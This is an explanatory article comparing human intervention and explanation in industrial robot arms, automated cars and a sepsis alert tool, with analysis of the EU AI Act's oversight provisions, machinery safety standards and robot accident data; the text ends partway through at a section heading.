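# Human Intervention and Explanation in Industrial Robots, Automated Driving and Clinical Decision Support

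## What do intervention and explanation mean for a robot, a car and a clinical tool?

Human oversight of an automated system means the arrangements that let people monitor the system while it is in use, understand it adequately and intervene. It is relevant wherever machines act or advise with some autonomy, which now includes factories, public roads and hospitals. Rules in all of these places call for a person to be able to step in, and many also call for someone to be able to account for what the machine did.

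Intervention is any human act that changes what a running system does. An explanation is an account, for a particular person, of why a system produced an output or will take an action. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a research seminar in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) write that effective oversight depends on causal power over the system, "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and intentions that fit the role. Intervention requires causal power, and explanation is one source of epistemic access. A worker who has a stop button but doesn't know where a robot arm will move next will press it too late or far too often, while a passenger who has a perfect explanation of a car's plan but no controls cannot change what the car does.

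The first example is a robot arm that hands parts to a worker at an assembly bench. It picks a part from a tray, carries it across the space they share and opens its gripper once the worker has hold of the part. The second is an automated car on a motorway, at first with a person in the driver's seat and later with passengers only. The third is a hospital alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software reads vital signs and laboratory results from the patient's record, calculates a risk score and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. It is a type of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.

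### The driving levels

The car needs a more detailed description because the person's job changes with the degree of automation. The usual scale for that degree comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The standard describes systems but sets no requirements for them.

At level 0 the person does all the driving. A level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 feature handles both, but the driver must still supervise the feature by watching the road and responding to whatever it misses. From level 3 upwards the feature is called an automated driving system, and it performs the whole driving task with no human supervising the road. A level 3 system works only within stated limits, such as traffic jams on motorways, and relies on a fallback user, who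 need not watch the road but must take over when the system issues a request. At level 4 the system also handles the fallback. If something fails or the car reaches its limits, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Level 5 is level 4 without the restrictions on where and when the system can drive.

At level 3, the fallback user must be receptive, which SAE International distinguishes from monitoring. Its example is a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even if they have not been watching it. The levels assign roles by design, regardless of what people do in practice, so a driver who stops watching the road at level 2 is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, likewise describes a person who is supposed to pay attention as still driving.

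### Forms of intervention

In rough order of strength, a person can do the following.

- Advise. The machine keeps the decision and the person supplies information. The clearest case is remote assistance for a driverless car. In an example from SAE International, a car stops before an object in its lane, and a distant person looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The system still does all the driving. A worker can advise the arm only if its controls accept such input, say a tap on a screen for screws before brackets.
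- Approve or veto. Nothing happens without the person's consent. The sepsis alert works like this by construction, since no antibiotic reaches the patient until a clinician orders it. The arm can hold on to a part until the worker pulls. In a moving car only the slower decisions leave room for approval, such as a lane change that the driver confirms.
- Override. The person replaces one decision or output with their own. A driver brakes because the cruise control has let the gap shrink in a bend. A doctor who puts a fever down to a transfusion, and treats that, has overridden the alert. The worker at the bench reaches past the gripper for a different part.
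- Limit. The system carries on within narrower bounds: a slower arm, a car that keeps off certain roads, a higher alert threshold on one ward. A line manager, fleet operator or hospital usually does this, rather than the person on the spot.
- Stop. The worker presses a button. (A protective stop, which the robot's safety functions trigger automatically, is not a human intervention.) A level 3 system hands back control at once when the user asks for it, whereas a level 4 or 5 system may delay doing so. Passengers without a driver may have less still: in the driverless scenario that Langer and colleagues describe, they can only contact a remote overseer. A hospital can switch the sepsis software off, which stops the alerts and does nothing about sepsis.
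- Take over. The person resumes the whole task. Level 3 depends on this. From a distance the equivalent is remote driving, in which somebody outside the car steers, brakes or accelerates it. The worker can fetch parts by hand. With the sepsis alert there is nothing to take over, at least on paper, because the clinician never gave the task away.

This order ranks interventions by how much of the machine's action the person replaces, which is a poor guide to how difficult they are. Pressing a stop button takes almost no skill, while taking over requires all the skill the task needs and an understanding of the current situation.

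### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe oversight in coarser terms. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system runs on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. A human in command has authority over the whole system, including whether to use it. A hospital is in command in this sense when it decides not to run the sepsis alert on its children's ward, and so is a fleet operator that withdraws its cars when snow is forecast.

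*Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces slightly different wording from a 2019 EU expert group. The group defined a human in the loop as able to intervene in every decision cycle, which it considered "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Its definition of on the loop also includes intervention during the system's design.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose roughly that risk should decide the arrangement, with a human in the loop for high and medium risk and on the loop for low risk. EDPS (2026), a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (the data protection authority for EU institutions), also calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, but it doesn't prescribe one arrangement for each level of risk. The proposed mapping fits driving badly. The risk is high, but nobody can approve each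 steering correction, so the level 2 driver is on the loop even though the mapping calls for a human in the loop. The categories also overlap. Kandikatla and Radeljić's main example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop.

### Time, safe states and what the person can perceive

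Most of the differences between the three examples come from more basic facts, starting with how much time people have to respond. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, sorts processes by this time. If operators can leave a process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. If a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do. Bainbridge argued that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Between these cases, drilled responses can "buy time", provided that operators practise them often on a realistic simulator.

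The robot arm leaves the least time to intervene, since it can reach a person's hand before they react. A level 3 car keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues a takeover request. At 108 km/h, it travels 150 metres in five seconds. The sepsis alert usually leaves minutes or hours, which is enough time for a clinician to check it, although Kandikatla and Radeljić point out that review can itself delay urgent decisions.

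The time a person has to intervene matters less if the system can wait in a safe state, which is a condition that it can enter by itself and in which the risk is acceptably low. For the robot arm this is normally standstill, though a stopped arm can still trap a hand. A car on a motorway needs a controlled stop, preferably out of the traffic, rather than just a power cut, and even a minimal risk condition may mean stopping in the lane. Some level 3 systems can pull over only when there is a clear hard shoulder, and SAE International does not count that partial ability as level 4. The sepsis alert has no safe state, because a sick patient may go untreated if it stays silent, and treating everybody would expose people without sepsis to drugs they do not need.

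The value of intervention also depends on whether the person perceives something the machine has missed. If not, intervention adds little except somebody to blame. In the example of the empty bag, the remote assistant saw the same camera images as the car and understood them better. A nurse may know things that are not in the record, such as the colour of a patient's skin or that he has just climbed the stairs. A worker can feel that a part is slipping. But Bainbridge observed that a computer may weigh more factors, faster, than any operator could check in real time. Distance also takes away much of what a driver would notice. Langer and colleagues list limited information and the difficulty of grasping a situation from afar among the problems of overseeing a fleet remotely.

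### Explanation, transparency and readable models

Transparency means that information about a system's purpose, data, performance and limits is available, whether or not anyone explains individual outputs. For the sepsis alert, this might be a document that describes the patients in the training data and states the share of true cases the alert misses. A hospital needs this information before it buys the software. A nurse who wants to know why one patient triggered an alert needs an explanation instead, such as that his lactate has doubled since midnight and his blood pressure is falling.

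A model simple enough to read directly is different from a complex model that comes with an explanation. If the score were a sum of points for heart rate, temperature and a few other signs, the nurse could redo the addition and see exactly where the score came from. An explanation of a complex model is often a second calculation that approximates the first, and the approximation can be wrong. Policy language tends to treat these ideas as one. As the law firm Freshfields summarises it in *Building trustworthy AI*, the EU guidelines' principle of "explicability" is that decisions should be transparent, comprehensible and open to explanation. Making a system readable can also make it less efficient. Bainbridge had already written that if operators must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even where others would be more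 efficient.

The right explanation depends on who receives it and when. Before use, operators need to know how the system behaves in general, such as where the robot arm moves, which roads the car can handle and which patients the clinical score works poorly for. A patient may only want to know that software is screening their record and that a clinician makes the decision. A regulator at this stage wants evidence that the design does what its maker claims.

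Explanations given while a system is acting must be brief. When a car suddenly requests help from a remote overseer, Langer and colleagues suggest giving the overseer the vehicle type, its location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action, perhaps as a short menu. The passenger has simpler questions, such as why the car has stopped and whether to stay inside.

After an incident, the investigator needs a timed record of what the sensors registered, what the system did and what the person did. The injured patient or passenger needs an account in plain words, and the regulator needs to know whether the same thing could happen in all the other units. One text will rarely serve all these readers, and a driver who has five seconds to act cannot use the investigator's log.

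### The hardest task and the least practice

So far we have assumed that a person is able to use the controls and the explanation. Bainbridge gave the classic reasons for doubting this. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing back and forth. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They need to know the current state of the process, too. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come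 in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once starts without that feel.

Watching is no easier. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Automatic alarms can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

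The five-page paper reports no experiment of its own, and its examples come from process plants and flight decks. Its reasoning still applies well to level 3 driving, where a person must resume a neglected task within seconds. It applies less to the worker at the bench, who mostly needs to be able to stop the arm. Level 3 has a further weakness, because the system issues a takeover request only if it recognises its own limits. Most automated decision systems cannot judge their limits accurately, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's digest of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor.

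Clinicians face a different danger, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated output, or overlook a problem it fails to flag, when other evidence should prevail. A doctor may order antibiotics because of an alert even though the examination suggests another cause, or miss a septic patient because no alert came. Later experiments measure how often this happens.

The opposite of automation bias is appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. If 30 of 100 sepsis alerts are correct, a nurse who distrusts the system and dismisses all 100 shows no automation bias but fails 30 patients. Workload can also change reliance in a way many people would not expect. In a study that Bainbridge quotes, operators left most of the work to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

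| | Robot arm | Car with a fallback user (level 3) | Car without a driver (level 4) | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person to act | Often under a second | At least several seconds | Little in motion, more once stopped | Minutes to hours |
| Safe state | Standstill, usually | A controlled stop, not always available automatically | A controlled stop that the system reaches itself | None |
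| What the person may perceive | A slipping part, a hand in the way | Odd traffic, a fault they can feel | The meaning of a scene, through the car's cameras | The patient at the bedside |
| Main intervention | Stop | Take over | Advise from a distance | Approve, veto or override |
| Who needs the explanation first | Worker | Fallback user | Remote assistant and passengers | Clinician |

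## What does the EU AI Act require, and which of the three fields does it reach?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. It prohibits a small number of practices and sets detailed requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including that people must be able to oversee them.

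The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the resulting text. The amendments changed which products the articles on oversight, information for users and the right to an explanation apply to, and when they start to apply, but left the wording of those articles unchanged.

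Most duties fall on the provider or the deployer. The provider develops a system, or commissions it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. The company that sells the sepsis alert is a provider and the hospital is a deployer, as are a robot manufacturer and a factory respectively. These roles fit cars less well. A taxi company could be a deployer, but a private motorist cannot, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. So even if the Act applied in full to cars, a privately owned level 3 car would have no deployer with a duty to train the fallback user.

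### Article 14: what the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from ordinary human behaviour. For example, it is foreseeable that a nurse at the end of a night shift will dismiss a list of alerts without reading them, and an instruction in the manual to read each one would probably not be enough to meet the provider's duty.

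Oversight comes fairly late in the order of precautions. Under Article 9, on risk management, the provider has to remove or reduce risks by design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. Article 14, on human oversight, likewise refers in particular to risks that persist despite the other requirements. A provider therefore cannot make up for a robot arm that swings at head height by adding a stop button. This order of precautions is close to Bainbridge's view that a failure that unfolds within seconds needs an automatic response.

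The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Unlike Kandikatla and Radeljić's proposal, the Act does not match each level of risk to a human in the loop or on the loop, so the provider has to justify the measures for its own product. It can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the sepsis alert, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the readings behind the score. A measure for the hospital might be to have a second clinician review any patient whose alerts a colleague has dismissed twice.

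Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

- They can understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. A worker at the bench might need to know that the arm's camera loses track of hands in dark gloves.
- They can remain aware of automation bias. The paragraph singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, which is exactly what the sepsis alert does. It is an odd duty to place on a manufacturer. A page in the training material might satisfy it, and a person can know about a bias and still have it.
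- They can interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance of sepsis or merely a place near the top of the scale.
- They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal is often impossible in practice: a doctor can cancel an order for antibiotics but cannot take back a dose.
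- They can intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This fits the sepsis alert badly, because the alert has no safe state.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Article 14 does not specify how many overseers other uses need, and it sets no reaction time or error rate for overseers in any use.

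Article 9 partly addresses how to establish that oversight is effective. Providers must test a high-risk system for compliance with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand. On a strict reading, the provider of the sepsis alert has to choose a metric for oversight, perhaps the share of false alerts that nurses catch in a trial, and test against it. On a lenient reading, a checklist is enough if it confirms that the button and the warning exist. I think the plain wording better supports the strict reading, but it doesn't specify which metric would count.

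### Articles 13 and 26: information and people

Article 13 governs the information that the provider gives the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with instructions that state its intended purpose, its tested and expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks, and the oversight measures. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. For example, if the sepsis alert misses more cases among dialysis patients, the hospital should learn this from the instructions.

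The duty to explain single outputs is weaker. The instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". If the software offers no such information, the provider seems to have nothing to describe, as long as deployers can still interpret the output. Article 13 is therefore mostly about transparency, and the information goes first to whoever buys and manages the software for the hospital, so the nurse benefits only if the hospital passes it on.

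Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior nurse who needs a consultant's permission to dismiss an alert lacks that authority, however well she understands the software. The Act does not define support, but it would naturally include enough time to check an alert.

The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that even correct use presents a risk, suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, so an investigator who asks for them later may find they have been deleted. Before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. For large companies, fines for breaching provider or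 deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties do not apply yet. A more general duty, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but the Omnibus softened this. They must now take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

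### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second is when the system is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. A system in this second group is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption does not apply if it profiles people.

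The Omnibus also clarified the term "safety component". Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Camera software that stops the robot arm when a hand comes near is plainly a safety component. Software that picks the arm's fastest path serves efficiency, but it should also count if its failure could make the arm hit a worker, whatever purpose the provider declares. The recitals, which are the legislators' explanatory notes, put more weight on the provider's declared purpose, so disputes over this boundary are likely.

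Annex I has two sections, and for the three running examples, which section covers a product matters more than most of the wording of Article 14. The AI Act applies directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the articles that amend the sector's own laws apply, so any duty of oversight has to come from the sector's laws.

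Medical devices are in Section A. If the sepsis alert is a medical device that needs outside assessment, its provider must comply with Article 14 from 2 August 2028, and the hospital must comply with Article 26. However, by 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that certain duties under the AI Act can be reduced. These include the provider's oversight duties under Article 14, but not the hospital's under Article 26.

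Machinery was also in Section A until the Omnibus moved it to Section B. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites possible overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and the need for simpler rules. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which has its own rules on stopping and controlling a machine. The additions must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must also provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028.

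Article 26 is missing from that list. The maker of the robot arm will face some version of the oversight requirement, but the AI Act will not require the factory to assign a competent overseer with the authority to act, or to tell workers about the system. Employers still have duties under general workplace safety law. The omission still matters, because Article 14 lets a provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer, and the Machinery Regulation will need another way to make sure someone carries them out.

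The Act also reaches cars indirectly. It amends the EU regulations on vehicle type approval, (EU) 2018/858, and general vehicle safety, (EU) 2019/2144. Under type approval, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the maker sells it. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the sector laws in Section B will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Machinery has a deadline for this, but the Omnibus sets none for cars. In the meantime, Member States may allow makers of Section B products to test high-risk AI in real conditions, under a plan agreed with the authorities, to check whether it meets those requirements.

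| | Robot arm | Automated car | Sepsis alert (as a medical device) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Machinery Regulation, Section B since July 2026 | Vehicle type-approval law | Section A, AI Act applies directly |
| Article 14 | Through new machinery requirements | Only through vehicle law | Yes, unless the Commission limits it |
| Article 26 | No | No | Yes |
| Article 86 | No | No | Only if the use is also in Annex III |
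| Date | 2 August 2028 | None set by the Omnibus | 2 August 2028 |

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that a deployer took on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the calculation inside the model.

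The Act's right to an explanation does not help a worker whose hand has been struck by a robot arm, because machinery enters the Act through Annex I and the movement of a gripper is hardly a decision with legal effects. It does not help a passenger whose car has stopped in a tunnel either.

The sepsis alert is a closer case. As a medical device it belongs to Annex I, which is not enough for Article 86 to apply, but under the Act one system can fall under both Annex I and Annex III. In medicine, the most likely example is software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Suppose a hospital uses the sepsis score this way, Annex III covers that use, and a patient with a low score waits four hours. She could ask what part the score played and what else determined her place in the queue.

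The hospital might reply that the triage nurse saw the score but decided on other grounds, in which case the hospital did not base the decision on the output. A patient on an ordinary ward has a harder case if the software missed his sepsis and gave no alert, because it is difficult to point to any decision at all. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation in place, so some patients may have a separate claim under data protection law.

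The Omnibus postponed the high-risk classification and the duties of providers and deployers, but not Article 86, which falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore took effect before the rules it depends on. Until December 2027, a deployer can argue that no system is yet high-risk in law, and the system's provider has no duty to supply the information that a good explanation would need.

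### The case for and against the delay

The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

The European Union justified the delay mainly on the grounds that standards were late. A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into specific technical ones, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. National authorities and assessment arrangements were also late, and the legislators concluded that companies faced a heavier burden than expected. The argument about standards is fairly strong for Article 14. Two makers of sepsis software could interpret "effectively overseen" very differently, and without a standard an outside assessor would have little basis for failing either.

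AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published the *Human oversight guideline*, which is devoted to Article 14. It refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024 and, unlike a harmonised standard, does not carry a presumption of compliance.

The main argument against the delay comes from the transitional rule in Article 111. Operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates have to comply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, state that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its sepsis software in July 2028, it can go on selling the same version to other hospitals for years without meeting the new requirements. Each month of delay therefore adds to the number of exempt products. The rule also gives providers a reason to avoid major redesigns,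 even one that would make a sepsis alert easier to oversee.

The exemption has limits. Medical device law still applies to the older version, and clinical software that nobody changes significantly is likely to become obsolete. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which might include software for some public hospitals, if they count as public authorities. But late standards explain only why companies needed more time before the duties began, not why a privately run hospital may use an unchanged older system indefinitely when legislators set a final date for public authorities.

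## How does an industrial robot protect people, and how can a worker stop it?

European machinery law relies as little as possible on workers reacting quickly. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It ranks precautions much as the AI Act does, with safe design first and warnings, training and protective equipment last. It requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

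A worker may react too slowly for a stop button to prevent an injury. Someone who sees the arm at the bench swing the wrong way may need half a second to press the button, even with a hand already near it. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres in that time, and it still has to brake. A designer might therefore choose a light arm with rounded edges, add a scanner that stops it when a person comes too close, and fit the button for whatever those measures miss.

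### Stopping the arm

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing the red button when something has gone wrong or is about to. A protective stop is automatic and happens, for instance, when somebody opens a gate or steps through a light curtain. The emergency button must work at all times and in every operating mode. It stays engaged until somebody deliberately releases it. Releasing it permits a restart but does not itself restart the robot, which protects anyone still reaching into the gripper.

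IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power.

- Category 0: the power to the motors goes off at once and the brakes bring the arm to rest. This depends on very few components, but the arm may leave its path and the hard braking wears its gears.
- Category 1: the controller brakes the arm first, and the power goes off once it is standing still.
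- Category 2: the controller brakes the arm and the power stays on, so the arm can hold its position and resume quickly. Something then has to keep checking that it really is still.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, while a protective stop can also be category 2. None of these categories frees a trapped hand, and locked brakes may hold the hand in place. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires the emergency stop, where necessary, to trigger or permit "safeguard movements", which could include backing the robot arm away.

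The two kinds of stop also differ in how reliable they must be. The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, uses performance levels from a, the lowest, to e. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the standards committee, gives level c as the default for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop. Level c allows one to three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and level d allows fewer than one. The protective stop has to be more reliable because people depend on it every time they walk up to the arm, while they may not use the emergency stop for months.

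Workers who have no other convenient way to halt a robot sometimes use the emergency stop at the end of a shift, and a sudden stop can make the gripper drop its load. The current edition of ISO 10218 therefore requires a separate safety function for a normal stop, which IBF Solutions expects to reduce this misuse.

### Controls for people inside the fence

A fence protects people by keeping them away from the robot, but it can't protect a technician who has to work near the robot to teach it a new path or clear a jam. For this work, the robot has other controls, including a mode selector. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the US standards institute ANSI, lists automatic, manual reduced-speed and manual high-speed modes. The selector must lock in each position, typically with a key, although access codes can replace it. A technician who sets the robot to manual and takes the key prevents anyone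 else from switching it back to automatic.

At reduced speed the arm may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. It travels at most 12.5 centimetres in the half second a person needs to react, so a technician standing an arm's length away can usually step back. The technician loses most of that time in high-speed manual mode, which exists because some faults in a path appear only at production speed.

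The technician also holds an enabling device, usually a three-position switch on the hand-held control unit. The arm can move only while the switch is in the middle position. If the technician lets go or squeezes harder, the robot makes a protective stop, because a frightened person may do either. This largely avoids the problem of reaction time, since the technician has to keep holding the switch in position for the robot to move. A technician who faints or falls also stops the robot without deciding to.

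The Machinery Regulation requires a similar arrangement whenever a machine must run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled. Dangerous functions may then run only while someone keeps operating a control, and only in conditions of reduced risk. Tripping a sensor must not be able to start them. If the design cannot meet all these conditions together, the manufacturer must make the work area safe by other means.

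### What people are doing when robots injure them

Accident records suggest that these controls matter more than one would expect from how smoothly automatic production runs. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths over those 26 years. According to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*, a robot struck the worker in 78% of the cases, often during maintenance on the robot. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths.

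The total is uncertain. EHS Today reports that NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research where Layne worked, had earlier counted at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is about 50% more deaths than Layne counted, in a shorter period. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* says that injury databases have no standard code for robots and little detail on how each incident happened, so the number depends on how a researcher searches. Neither count includes the hours people spent near robots, so they can't show whether the work became safer as robots spread.

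Non-fatal injuries are more common than deaths and give a clearer picture of what the worker was doing. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 robot accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but Lee and colleagues say these also occurred during abnormal jobs, such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly or checking whether a product was in order. The robot caught or crushed part of someone's body in 52% of all the accidents and hit someone in 36%. Hands and fingers were the most common site of injury, at 31%, followed by the head and face at 24%.

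Individual deaths fit the same pattern. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a 1984 case in which the back end of a robot pinned a die-casting operator against a steel safety bar. He had 15 years of die-casting experience and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. According to news reports, a robot at a South Korean produce plant crushed a man who was there to inspect it in November 2023.

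Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents they studied directly to unsafe behaviour, including going into dangerous places. This fairly describes the last step before an accident but reveals little about who was at fault. If a worker clears debris from a moving robot because a full stop loses ten minutes of production, the slow restart is also a cause. The Machinery Regulation requires machinery to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations.

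### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced one from 2011. Part 1, published as ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the arm, which it treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers what a factory installs. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, defines a robot application as the arm's gripper or other tool, the workpiece, the task program and the intended use, and a robot cell as that application with safeguards in place. The safeguards may be a fence, scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions. A factory that buys an arm and assembles the rest itself has to meet Part 2, just as a specialist firm would.

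Nelson Shea, who chaired the ISO working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, says the main change is that the standard now states requirements that careful readers previously had to infer. The old Part 1 required only a few safety functions. The new one requires more than 20, and every manufacturer, including her employer, had gaps to close. Her example of a newly explicit requirement is a safety factor for lifting, though she knew of no problems caused by leaving it unstated. Part of the benefit is therefore that buyers can compare products more easily, and not every new clause will necessarily prevent an accident.

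The old edition also required performance level d, with a particular fault-tolerant design, for all safety-related control functions. The new edition gives each function a default level, and designers can justify a different one through a more thorough risk assessment. This is more precise, but it also allows a lower level if the assessment supports it. Arms too weak to pose a significant hazard are in a new Class I, which usually needs only level b. The standard specifies a test of the maximum force these arms can exert. Nearly all industrial robots are in Class II, which has stricter requirements.

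The new edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that work close to people, and applies the word "collaborative" to the application rather than the robot. The same arm at the bench may be harmless when it hands over foam blocks and dangerous when it hands over sheet metal with sharp edges. A robot sold as "collaborative" is therefore at most a robot suited to collaborative applications.

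On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive, with the usual presumption of compliance. However, the Machinery Regulation replaces that directive less than five months later.

### Sharing a space without a fence

The standard describes three ways to let people and robots work in the same space. In one, hand-guided control, the worker holds a handle on the robot's arm and leads it, for example to fit a heavy door to a car body. The arm carries the weight and follows the worker's hand at limited speed, and it stops when the worker releases the enabling switch. Because the worker decides every movement, they have little to predict about what the arm will do.

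In speed and separation monitoring, the robot may move while people are nearby, but it must be able to stop before anyone reaches it. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person and the controller compares it with a minimum:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, slowing at a constant rate.

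| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m together with Z_d and Z_r |
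| Z_d | Uncertainty in the measured position of the person | Included above |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the position of the robot | Included above |

The total is 1.09 metres. More than half of it comes from the person's own movement, which the robot can reduce only by stopping sooner. If the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second as somebody approaches and can brake at the same rate, it stops in 0.075 seconds and the minimum falls to about 0.51 metres. If a heavy part doubles the stopping time at full speed to 0.6 seconds, the minimum rises to 1.72 metres. The calculation therefore has to use the worst load and speed in the application. It also assumes that people move no faster than 1.6 metres per second, so it may not protect someone who runs or trips towards the arm.

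The method also does not work when the arm at the bench hands a part to the worker, because the distance between them is then zero. Either the arm stands still under monitoring while the worker takes the part, or the designer has to make contact safe.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

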